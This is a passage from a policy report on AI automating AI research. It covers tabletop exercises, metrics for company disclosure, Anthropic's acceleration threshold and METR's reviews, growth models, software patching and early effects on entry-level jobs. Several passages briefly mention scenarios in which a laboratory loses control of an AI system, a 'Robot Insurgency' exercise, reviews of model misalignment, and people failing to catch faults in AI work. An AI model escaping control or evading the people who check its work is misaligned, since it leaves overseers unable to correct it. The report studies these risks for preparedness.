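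In a scenario called "Two Moonshots", participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and some wanted to bypass normal government procedure (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants in a "Robot Insurgency" scenario wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan written in advance (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues 2025, *Infinite Potential*). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

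Other exercises focus more on the AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology gave participants ambiguous intelligence that a leading laboratory might have lost control of an AI system, then added signs of foreign interference (IST's *Responding to the Unknown*). In *Intelligence Rising*, a board game that academics have developed since 2019, players run companies as well as governments. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the players usually end up in a race, and the companies stress safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relays a report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere are also practising for a public and political backlash after an AI disaster, most likely a cyberattack.

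Economic disruption has had less attention, but *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 RAND games about it. Players worked out which capabilities and ready-made plans they would need if economic stability, public trust in institutions and technical control were all threatened at once.

These exercises don't show how likely such crises are, because the designers wrote the acceleration into the scenario. Most of the reports also record what participants said they would want, which is weaker evidence than watching them use it. *Intelligence Rising* provides better evidence because it records how people behave when they have something to win. But a player who cuts the safety budget loses nothing after the game, and may only be acting the way people expect a technology company to act.

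### An illustration: joining the laboratory to the benefits office

The following exercise is an invented illustration. One group of players runs an AI company, the other runs a government, and each group sees only its own column.

| Time | The company sees | The government sees |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Methods are improving three times as fast as six months ago, perhaps only because of a backlog of old ideas | Nothing |
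| Week 4 | A new model can handle most payroll and insurance cases | Rumours in the press |
| Week 12 | Large customers cancel outsourcing contracts | Weekly benefit claims jump from 15,000 to 35,000 |
| Week 16 | The next model is ready to train, and rivals have not paused | Tax receipts fall short |

The benefits agency can process 20,000 claims a week and needs 12 weeks to double that. If it starts hiring when claims jump, the backlog grows by 15,000 a week for 12 weeks and reaches 180,000. A person who applies at that point waits four and a half weeks, even with the new staff in place. If the company shares what it knows in week 4 and the agency starts hiring at once, the backlog peaks at 60,000 and the wait is a week and a half.

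The organisers could run the exercise many times and randomly choose the runs in which the company has to share its week 0 figures. Comparing when the agency starts hiring with and without this rule would show how much the rule helps, at least among these players. Some runs should be false alarms, in which the backlog of old ideas runs out and claims never rise. Otherwise players will learn that the alarm is always right, and the exercise won't test how the agency explains to the finance minister why it hired thousands of people it didn't need.

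## What should AI companies measure, and what should trigger action?

A company can warn others that its research is accelerating only if it keeps the right records and has decided in advance which results should trigger a warning. The leading companies now publish benchmark scores, staff surveys and counts of what their agents do, but they disclose little about how they divide staff time, money and computing power. Anthropic has a numerical threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it announced in November 2026 that it had met, based on what it expects from future models.

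### What company records could reveal

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Seven come from experiments and surveys, three from daily operations, and four from how a company organises its staff, money, computing power and permissions for AI agents.

In one of the experiments, people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI would do the same research task. If AI alone did as well as people with AI, the people would be adding nothing to that task. Companies would also survey staff on how much AI speeds up different teams. If AI made model training teams three times as productive but safety teams only 1.5 times as productive, new capabilities could advance faster than the safeguards, and a company-wide average wouldn't show the gap.

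Staff would fill in a second survey for major decisions, such as launching a training run. They would record whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. This comes closer than any benchmark to measuring AI's role in the strategic work that people still do. But staff may understate that role to protect their reputations, and companies would be reluctant to share answers that reveal so much about their strategy.

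The operational metrics cover how researchers spend their time and how well people keep control of work done by AI, for example how many faults they miss.

### Four measures and their innocent explanations

The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to computing:

capital share (%) = R&D compute spending / total R&D spending × 100

A rise in the capital share of R&D spending could mean that AI is taking over work that people used to do, but it could also have other causes. Suppose a company spends $4 billion a year on R&D compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 67%. Spending another $2 billion on running agents would raise the share to 75%. So would spending that $2 billion on a larger training run, or a 50% rise in the price of computing with no change in how anyone works.

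The split of compute helps separate these cases. Chan and colleagues would divide it among training, experiments, evaluation, internal use of finished models, and service to customers. In the example, only the extra agents raise the share going to internal use. Comparing internal use with customer use also helps distinguish automation from ordinary growth, which tends to raise both. The comparison can still mislead, because the ratio of internal to customer use rises if customers leave. Internal use may also fall if agents need less compute to do the same work.

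A company could track how researchers spend their time with software that classifies what is on their screens. If people spent fewer hours writing code and more hours instructing agents and checking the results, that would be strong evidence of automation. A change in priorities could also shift these hours, for example if a team switched from developing new methods to preparing a release. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and some employees would probably object to being tracked. A fall in checking time is especially hard to interpret, because agents may be making fewer mistakes or people may have stopped looking for them.

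Headcount is the easiest of the four to misread. It could fall because AI has replaced researchers, or because the company has lost funding or changed strategy. It could also rise despite automation, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable as AI speeds up the rest. A company might keep hiring people for that work until AI can do it too. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, yet Cotra assumes that its human workforce is still growing at about the old rate. Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and leave out people who build products, since a growing product division could otherwise hide a shrinking research group.

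Most of the 14 metrics describe automation that has already happened. They could also miss the most important step, because automating the last human task might barely change the figures but greatly accelerate progress.

### A second list of indicators

Toner and colleagues compiled their own 14 indicators at the Georgetown workshop, in three categories: broad AI abilities, benchmarks for AI research, and signs from inside companies. Abilities and benchmarks can give early warning because AI systems can do a task before companies rely on them for it. Signs from inside companies reflect real use but tend to appear later.

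They marked three indicators as especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of tasks that AI can complete, measures of research progress such as compute multipliers, and researchers' own impressions. They gave neither mark to the distribution of spending or to employment patterns, although Chan and colleagues recommend capital share and headcount as relatively straightforward for companies to track. An accounts department could produce both figures quickly, but neither is very informative without the other indicators.

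Some of the workshop's ideas have no close match among the 14 metrics. One is the share of experiment compute that goes to experiments designed by AI, which would show how much managers trust AI's research taste. Another is the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it has released. A widening gap could mean the company is keeping an advantage to itself, though longer safety testing would also widen it.

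### What companies publish now

| Measure | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skills | Frequent results from companies and outside testers | Good tests of choosing directions |
| Staff surveys | Occasional results from Anthropic | Regular surveys that compare safety teams with others |
| Efficiency of methods | Pretraining loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress |
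| Researchers' time | OpenAI's counts of agents' running time and output | How people divide their hours |
| Headcount | Rough estimates from sources such as LinkedIn | Regular counts by research team |
| Split of compute | Outside estimates and a few details from OpenAI | A regular breakdown that includes internal agents |
| Capital share | Epoch AI's estimates of some of the spending | The share itself, on a common definition |
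| AI's role in major decisions | Anthropic's estimate of how much R&D work AI leads | Which decisions AI shapes, and how |

Companies have most readily published results that make their models look capable. Chan and colleagues expected this for benchmarks, because strong results help with marketing and recruitment. Anthropic's August risk report describes how the company monitors its internal use of AI, but outsiders have no regularly published figures on human control to compare across companies.

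### Three companies' thresholds

More data may not settle how far automation will go. At the workshop, people who expected slow progress could argue that AI had automated only the easy tasks, while those who expected fast progress could blame any remaining weakness on poor software tools, which developers would soon fix. A company can limit such arguments by stating in advance which result would change its behaviour.

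Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold for AI-accelerated progress when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

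Both conditions leave room for judgment. METR's factor of 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's recent pace of progress to its average pace before October 2025. If the fastest sustained pace in that period was a fifth above the average, the factor measured against it would be only 1.6. People could also disagree about whether to count the whole acceleration or only AI's part in it.

The other two companies' 2025 frameworks focus on what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against a 2024 baseline. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development, so people must decide what counts as significant.

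OpenAI's "High" threshold is much easier to reach than Anthropic's. Suppose an assistant doubles a researcher's labour, which is a generous assumption because two people rarely get twice as much done as one. If labour and compute contribute equally to research, methods then improve 1.4 times as fast. If better methods supply half of all progress, overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast.

What a company must do when a model crosses a threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. In 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research, each with required safeguards. One was fully automating entry-level research work, and the other was dramatically accelerating effective scaling. Under its old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing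 development* reports that the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors continued.

Anthropic can also change the threshold. It lists three new versions of the policy between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among the changes since the previous report. Revisions can fix a bad definition, but outsiders can rely less on a threshold that the company can change before reaching it.

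A stronger policy could require different actions depending on whether the company "expects" a doubling or "observes" one. The company could have to brief governments and expand its own checks when it expects a doubling, and limit what agents may do without approval once it observes one. A benefits agency that needs months to hire staff would gain most from the earlier notice.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

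METR had already found fault with Anthropic's evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automated research, but it based that conclusion on other evidence because it found the report's own case inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

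Anthropic published its next assessment, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August. A blog post by a cybersecurity writer, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. Anthropic still publicly put the acceleration below a factor of two.

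By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The next day, Cotra concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

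Anthropic then made two statements that seem to conflict. A document dated 9 November that accompanied Claude Mythos 5.2 said the company did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, because the first statement is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

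Measurement alone could not have settled whether the acceleration had reached the threshold of 2, because METR's overall estimate, as Mowshowitz summarises it, ranges from about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic relied on its expectations, which let it act without waiting for a clearer result. But outsiders can't check those expectations, because Anthropic redacted details of its forecasts from METR's assessment.

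### Who can see the evidence?

METR's access to Anthropic has varied from one review to the next. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information Anthropic supplied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal risk report. The terms of that review allowed Anthropic to block publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

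In October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study the inner workings of AI models.

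| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one staff interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit the text, with METR approving the final version |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact any part or veto publication |
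| METR on research acceleration | Extensive internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR can disclose that it did so |
| METR staff placed at Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

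An assessor's right to disclose redactions is valuable even when the evidence stays secret, because it lets readers know roughly what is missing. In its November assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because examiners have legal powers and work for a public authority, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic withdrew the invitation, METR could protest but could not demand the records.

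### Should reporting be compulsory?

Outsiders depend mostly on what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues expect these releases to be patchy, because companies have little incentive to collect some figures, consider others commercially sensitive, and may favor those that attract investors. Chan and colleagues note that a company that fears government intervention may instead understate how much it has automated. A law requiring companies to report these figures could also require common definitions and outside checks.

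Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of voluntary risk reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with revealing a great deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

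Existing laws require companies to report few of these figures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

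Companies worry that disclosure would help their rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. A detail that speeds up a rival also leaves everyone else less time to prepare, so the worry isn't purely commercial. How much weight it deserves depends on the figure. Competitors can learn what to work on from a list of bottlenecks, and a breakdown of compute shows where a company expects its next gains. Capital share reveals much less, and Chan and colleagues rate it as only moderately sensitive because it doesn't directly expose particular techniques.

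Both groups suggest sharing some figures only with governments. Chan and colleagues would consider combining companies' figures into industry-wide totals. But if only two companies contributed, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. A total could also hide a sudden acceleration at one company, which a government would most want to know about. Agencies would therefore need each company's figures, even if the public saw only the total.

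Legally requiring companies to share information could also make them less open. Workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. A strict duty might give lawyers more control over what staff disclose. If the law listed today's metrics, companies could also end up collecting them after they stopped being useful.

A short public list of measures and a longer confidential one would address many of these objections. Companies could publish their capital share, their research headcount by team, and how long they use their best model before releasing it. They could tell government agencies confidentially how they split their compute and what role AI played in major decisions. The agencies could revise the confidential list without a new law.

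Lawmakers can also demand evidence case by case. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena is most useful when lawmakers know what to ask for. Employees may know this before lawmakers do, but most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and automating AI research is legal. SB 53 goes further, with protections designed for employees of frontier AI companies.

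## How would faster AI research reach the rest of the economy?

Better AI models affect the wider economy by making some kinds of work cheaper. Firms then have to adopt the models and reorganise around them before wages, prices and output change much. Faster AI research directly speeds up the fall in costs, but not adoption or reorganisation. Economists who expect modest growth and those who expect explosive growth disagree mainly about how long these slower steps can hold growth back.

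### From a better model to a cheaper task

AI research could accelerate without improving the abilities that most employers would pay for. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI itself, from "broad" ones, which raise output elsewhere. Research can keep accelerating even if only the narrow capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. It could still spread to other work, for example if a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

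Even a capable model may cost more than the work it replaces. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients by eye makes up about 6% of their work, so automating the checks would save at most $14,400 a year, far less than a custom computer-vision system cost. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more workers. Across the American economy, 80% of such visual tasks could technically be automated, but only 23%, measured by pay, were worth automating.

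Those estimates use 2022 wages and assume that each firm pays to adapt a model to its own needs. General-purpose models that accept photographs have since removed much of that cost, so the 23% figure is now mostly outdated. Brookings estimated that the share could reach 88% if suppliers sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices. Even with a shared system, the bakery would need a camera above the bench and someone to throw out the bad flour.

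### Adoption and reorganisation

Buyers also need to know how often a system fails. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute), describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases. When mistakes are that dangerous, hospitals and regulators want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect however quickly developers produce the next version. Automating physical work adds another delay because someone has to build and install the machines.

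Economists surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a study published in 2026. Nine in ten reported that AI had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, according to Cunningham and colleagues. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

Adopting a tool is usually quicker than redesigning an organisation around it. American factories began buying electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their buildings around the motors. AI companies have met the same problem on a shorter timescale. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code, and that its staff were producing more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Most firms have less technical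 skill than Anthropic and would probably take longer to notice and remove such a bottleneck.

### Prices and wages

Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 on labour to draft a contract, including $400 on research. AI does the research for $40, so the contract now costs $640. If competition forces the firm to pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 36%, and people who used to do without a lawyer may hire one. But each contract now needs only $600 of labour, so the firm must sell 67% more contracts to keep all its staff busy. If it keeps the saving as profit, the price won't fall and there is no reason for sales to rise.

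Lawyers who lose their jobs look for other work, which can push down wages in the occupations they enter. In 2024, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this process in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that growing computing power lets machines do increasingly complex ones. The effect on wages depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

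If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and automation moves slowly enough, wages can rise forever. Investors keep adding machines, and workers on the remaining tasks become more valuable because they have more capital to work with. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation moves faster than investment and too many people compete for the remaining tasks. Rising wages wouldn't show whether there is a limit, because wages can rise for years before they collapse.

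Trammell and Korinek, in a review of research on economic growth under advanced AI, explain why it is uncertain whether wages would rise or fall after full automation. Total pay is output multiplied by labour's share of it, and output could rise sharply while labour's share falls sharply. If output triples and labour's share falls from 60% to 15%, total pay drops by a quarter. With the same fall in labour's share, a tenfold rise in output would multiply total pay by 2.5.

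The speed of economic change matters separately from its final outcome. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the costs of moving workers between industries may rise with the pace of change. Some economists argue that this happened when Chinese imports surged into the United States in the 2000s.

### Why some models give slow growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. The calculation has two parts:

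productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving

Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that 23% of those are worth automating, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66%. The 23% comes from the same computer-vision research as the bakery example. Replacing it with 88%, the figure for systems sold to whole industries, raises the gain to about 2.5%, or a quarter of a percentage point a year. Old cost data therefore explain only part of why the estimate is small. The formula also counts savings on existing tasks but not new products or faster scientific progress, which would matter most if AI transformed research.

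As of July 2026, Acemoglu considered it likely that AI would displace 10% of jobs within a decade, according to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026). This is consistent with a small productivity gain, because if AI does a job only slightly more cheaply than a person, the employer saves little but the worker still loses the job.

A 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, allows much larger effects. It combines the economy's tasks using the same CES formula that economists use to combine research labour and compute. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the ones that are hard to automate, which economists call weak links, limit output. Tasks that become cheaper also make up a smaller share of spending, so even rapid automation can produce steady growth.

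The next table shows how much output could rise if machines did unlimited amounts of the automated tasks at no cost, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Real machines need chips and energy, so these figures are upper limits.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
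| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Automating the first half of all tasks at most doubles output if displaced workers stay out of work, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten. So growth could be fairly ordinary while most tasks are being automated and very fast near the end. By the same calculation, free and unlimited software would make the United States only about 2% richer if software accounts for 2% of its output.

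Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American data. Machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so an economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) reports that this accounts for about half of past growth. When Jones and Tonetti simulated the future, output was only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion in an article published that summer, according to Conversable Economist (2026). He accepted that AI's abilities would keep growing very rapidly but expected modest effects on growth for a decade or two.

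### What makes growth explode

Faster automation makes forecast growth much higher. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", named after the rapid improvement of computer chips, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) forecasts at least 30%, mainly because its author thinks automation will happen earlier than this scenario assumes.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two feedback loops: progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks in other sectors led to a singularity (growth without limit in a finite time) within six years. Weak links didn't prevent this if automation advanced quickly enough. But the result depends on the same poorly measured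 rate at which ideas get harder to find.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model, lets users vary these assumptions. The first part turns investment into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automation into output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can choose how well tasks substitute for one another and how much effective compute full automation requires. They can also assume that displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave work for good, the same two extremes as in the table. Workers who need a year to retrain fall between these extremes.

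The model leaves out AI's help with science in general, which could make its growth forecasts too low, but it also leaves out the role of data, so it may predict automation too early. It assumes that a single planner invests for everyone's benefit, whereas real AI companies compete. It doesn't calculate wages or prices, so it can't be used to work out who gains from the growth.

Forecasts of slow and explosive growth differ mainly in how soon they assume machines can do the essential tasks that still need people. If a few of these tasks still need people for decades, progress elsewhere adds relatively little. If machines take over the last of them, they can build more machines without human labour, and growth can accelerate. Automating the production of ideas would speed this up, but Trammell and Korinek conclude that it may not transform growth by itself, whereas fully automating ordinary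 production would.

### Does research come first?

In one possible sequence, AI companies automate their own research while most offices and factories work much as before. The automated researchers then remove the remaining obstacles, such as weak robotics, and the economy changes suddenly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) starts from this argument.

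Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) attributes to research and development only about 0.4 percentage points of the roughly 1.9% a year by which American labour productivity has grown since 1988. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so companies have far more to gain from automating ordinary work.

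Epoch AI also argued that scientific work takes more than abstract reasoning. It looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve equipment, coordination with other people, or long and complicated projects. A system able to do all 14 could also do most other jobs, so Epoch AI expected several waves of visible job disruption before AI transformed science or growth.

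Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI researchers, who do almost all their work on computers. An AI system could automate AI research without doing any physical lab work. Early evidence also fits the view that AI will automate AI research before other work, since agents write most of the code at leading AI companies while most executives elsewhere reported no effect from AI. But Epoch AI's argument is about replacing researchers completely. AI research still needs people to choose directions and question odd results, and managers, lawyers and doctors need the same kind of judgment. If models acquire that judgment, they may become able to do much of the work in those professions at about the same time as they become able to replace AI researchers.

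AI research could still be automated first, because an AI company can start using its new model the day it finishes training, while a hospital may take years to adopt it. The order would greatly affect the warning people got. If broad automation came first, people would see jobs disappear well before growth accelerated dramatically. If research came first, institutions would have less time to respond, because employment figures might look normal until the new systems were used outside the lab.

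Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research can keep accelerating on its own only if research productivity rises by at least 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then compared two Claude models 16 points apart, assuming that the fourfold productivity gain Anthropic researchers reported was accurate. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the 15% threshold.

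The true average is probably lower, since self-reports tend to run high, but recent gains per point may be above the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They published this estimate in September 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR's finding alone doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too.

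### Who sets the pace?

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement, "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 people had signed by 15 July.

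The number of signatures is weak evidence for any particular forecast, because the signatories endorsed cautious wording and no specific policy. Some also have ties to AI companies. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, and Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Acemoglu signed because he sees AI companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence as effectively a plan to displace people from meaningful work. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and objected that policymakers would be steering AI before they had any idea what they were doing.

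In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly the technology improves. Clinical trials take years, for example, so a model that speeds up drug design won't speed up treatment by as much. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently, rather than concluding that governments should simply wait.

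Both positions call for institutions to prepare, but they differ over how much time there is. Korinek argues that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may give them only a few years. If so, a government needs unemployment support in place before it knows how many people will need it. Kapoor and colleagues' view leaves more time to learn from early adoption. But if a government follows their advice and speeds up drug approval, it removes one of the delays their view depends on.

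Institutions can slow the development of AI as well as its effects. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress depends on ever more computing power, these cancellations affect how fast research can go.

Slow institutions may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that growth accelerates only if machines take over the vast majority of weak links, but an attacker needs to damage only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would not transform the economy, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system.

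### When finding flaws outpaces fixing them

Software security already shows how a fast step can overwhelm a slow one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could find weaknesses in their software. Within weeks, the model had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical severity. Anthropic concluded that the main limit on defence had moved from finding flaws to fixing them fast enough.

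To fix a software flaw, a developer has to confirm that the report is correct, write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else and release it. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the patch. AI can help with the writing and checking, but a hospital may still have to find a time when it can switch off a scanner, and a bank may have to test the patch with programs that only it uses.

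A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Suppose they need 20 days to turn that knowledge into an attack, and a company installs patches after 14. The company is safe from attacks made this way. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 12 days, even though its security team works as well as before.

In response, Microsoft has told businesses not to delay Windows security updates by more than three days, according to Techstrong TV's *Economists Warn AI Could Outpace the Industrial Revolution*, which also reports that the company found 206 vulnerabilities in its products in June 2026. Those delays used to last weeks. Shorter delays give companies less time to catch a faulty update, like the one from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

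AI may eventually relieve some of the pressure it has created. Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website before they reached users. But AI also produces far more code to review. Developers recorded about a billion changes in 2025 on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. By mid-2026, they were recording 275 million a week. Even if each change contained fewer flaws, the total number of flaws could still rise, and every organisation would have to install the fixes.

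## Which jobs are affected first, and what does the evidence show so far?

The earliest effects of AI on jobs have appeared in hiring. American employers are hiring fewer young people for office work that AI can partly do. Economists have found this pattern in payroll records, household surveys and government data, but they still disagree about how much of it AI has caused. None of these sources shows widespread job losses across the economy.

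### Why junior office work comes first

Software work is exposed because it is already digital and easy to check, which is also why agents took over coding inside the AI companies. An employer can give a model a task, see whether the result works and try again at little cost.

Junior professionals do a lot of work like this. A senior lawyer, analyst or engineer assigns them research, first drafts and routine analysis, then reviews what comes back. These tasks suit a model well because someone has already separated them from the rest of the job, described them and agreed to check the results.

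*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI's effect on a job also depends on the kind of knowledge the job needs. Codified knowledge is written down and can be taught in a classroom, while tacit knowledge comes from practice and mentorship. Models learn mostly from text, so they should more easily replace codified knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after controlling for how many people in each occupation have degrees, so it may only show that graduate jobs in general did badly.

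Few whole jobs are at risk yet. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in the median occupation where people use AI, they use it for about 21% of tasks. Only around 3% of occupations use AI for more than three-quarters of their tasks. If AI saves each of a firm's analysts a few hours a week, the firm can't easily eliminate any one analyst's job, but it may decide not to replace the next analyst who leaves.

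### How hiring can fall before layoffs rise

A firm that leaves a post empty instead of laying someone off pays no severance, keeps the people who know its business and can reverse the decision a month later. It can also act on a guess about what AI will soon do. One IT services firm told Federal Reserve officials that it had paused hiring plans while it considered using AI instead, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

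Unemployment can rise this way even if nobody extra loses a job. Let s be the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month, f the share of unemployed people who find one, and u the unemployment rate. Unemployment holds steady when the two flows are equal, so s × (1 − u) = f × u. Solving for u gives

steady-state unemployment = s / (s + f)

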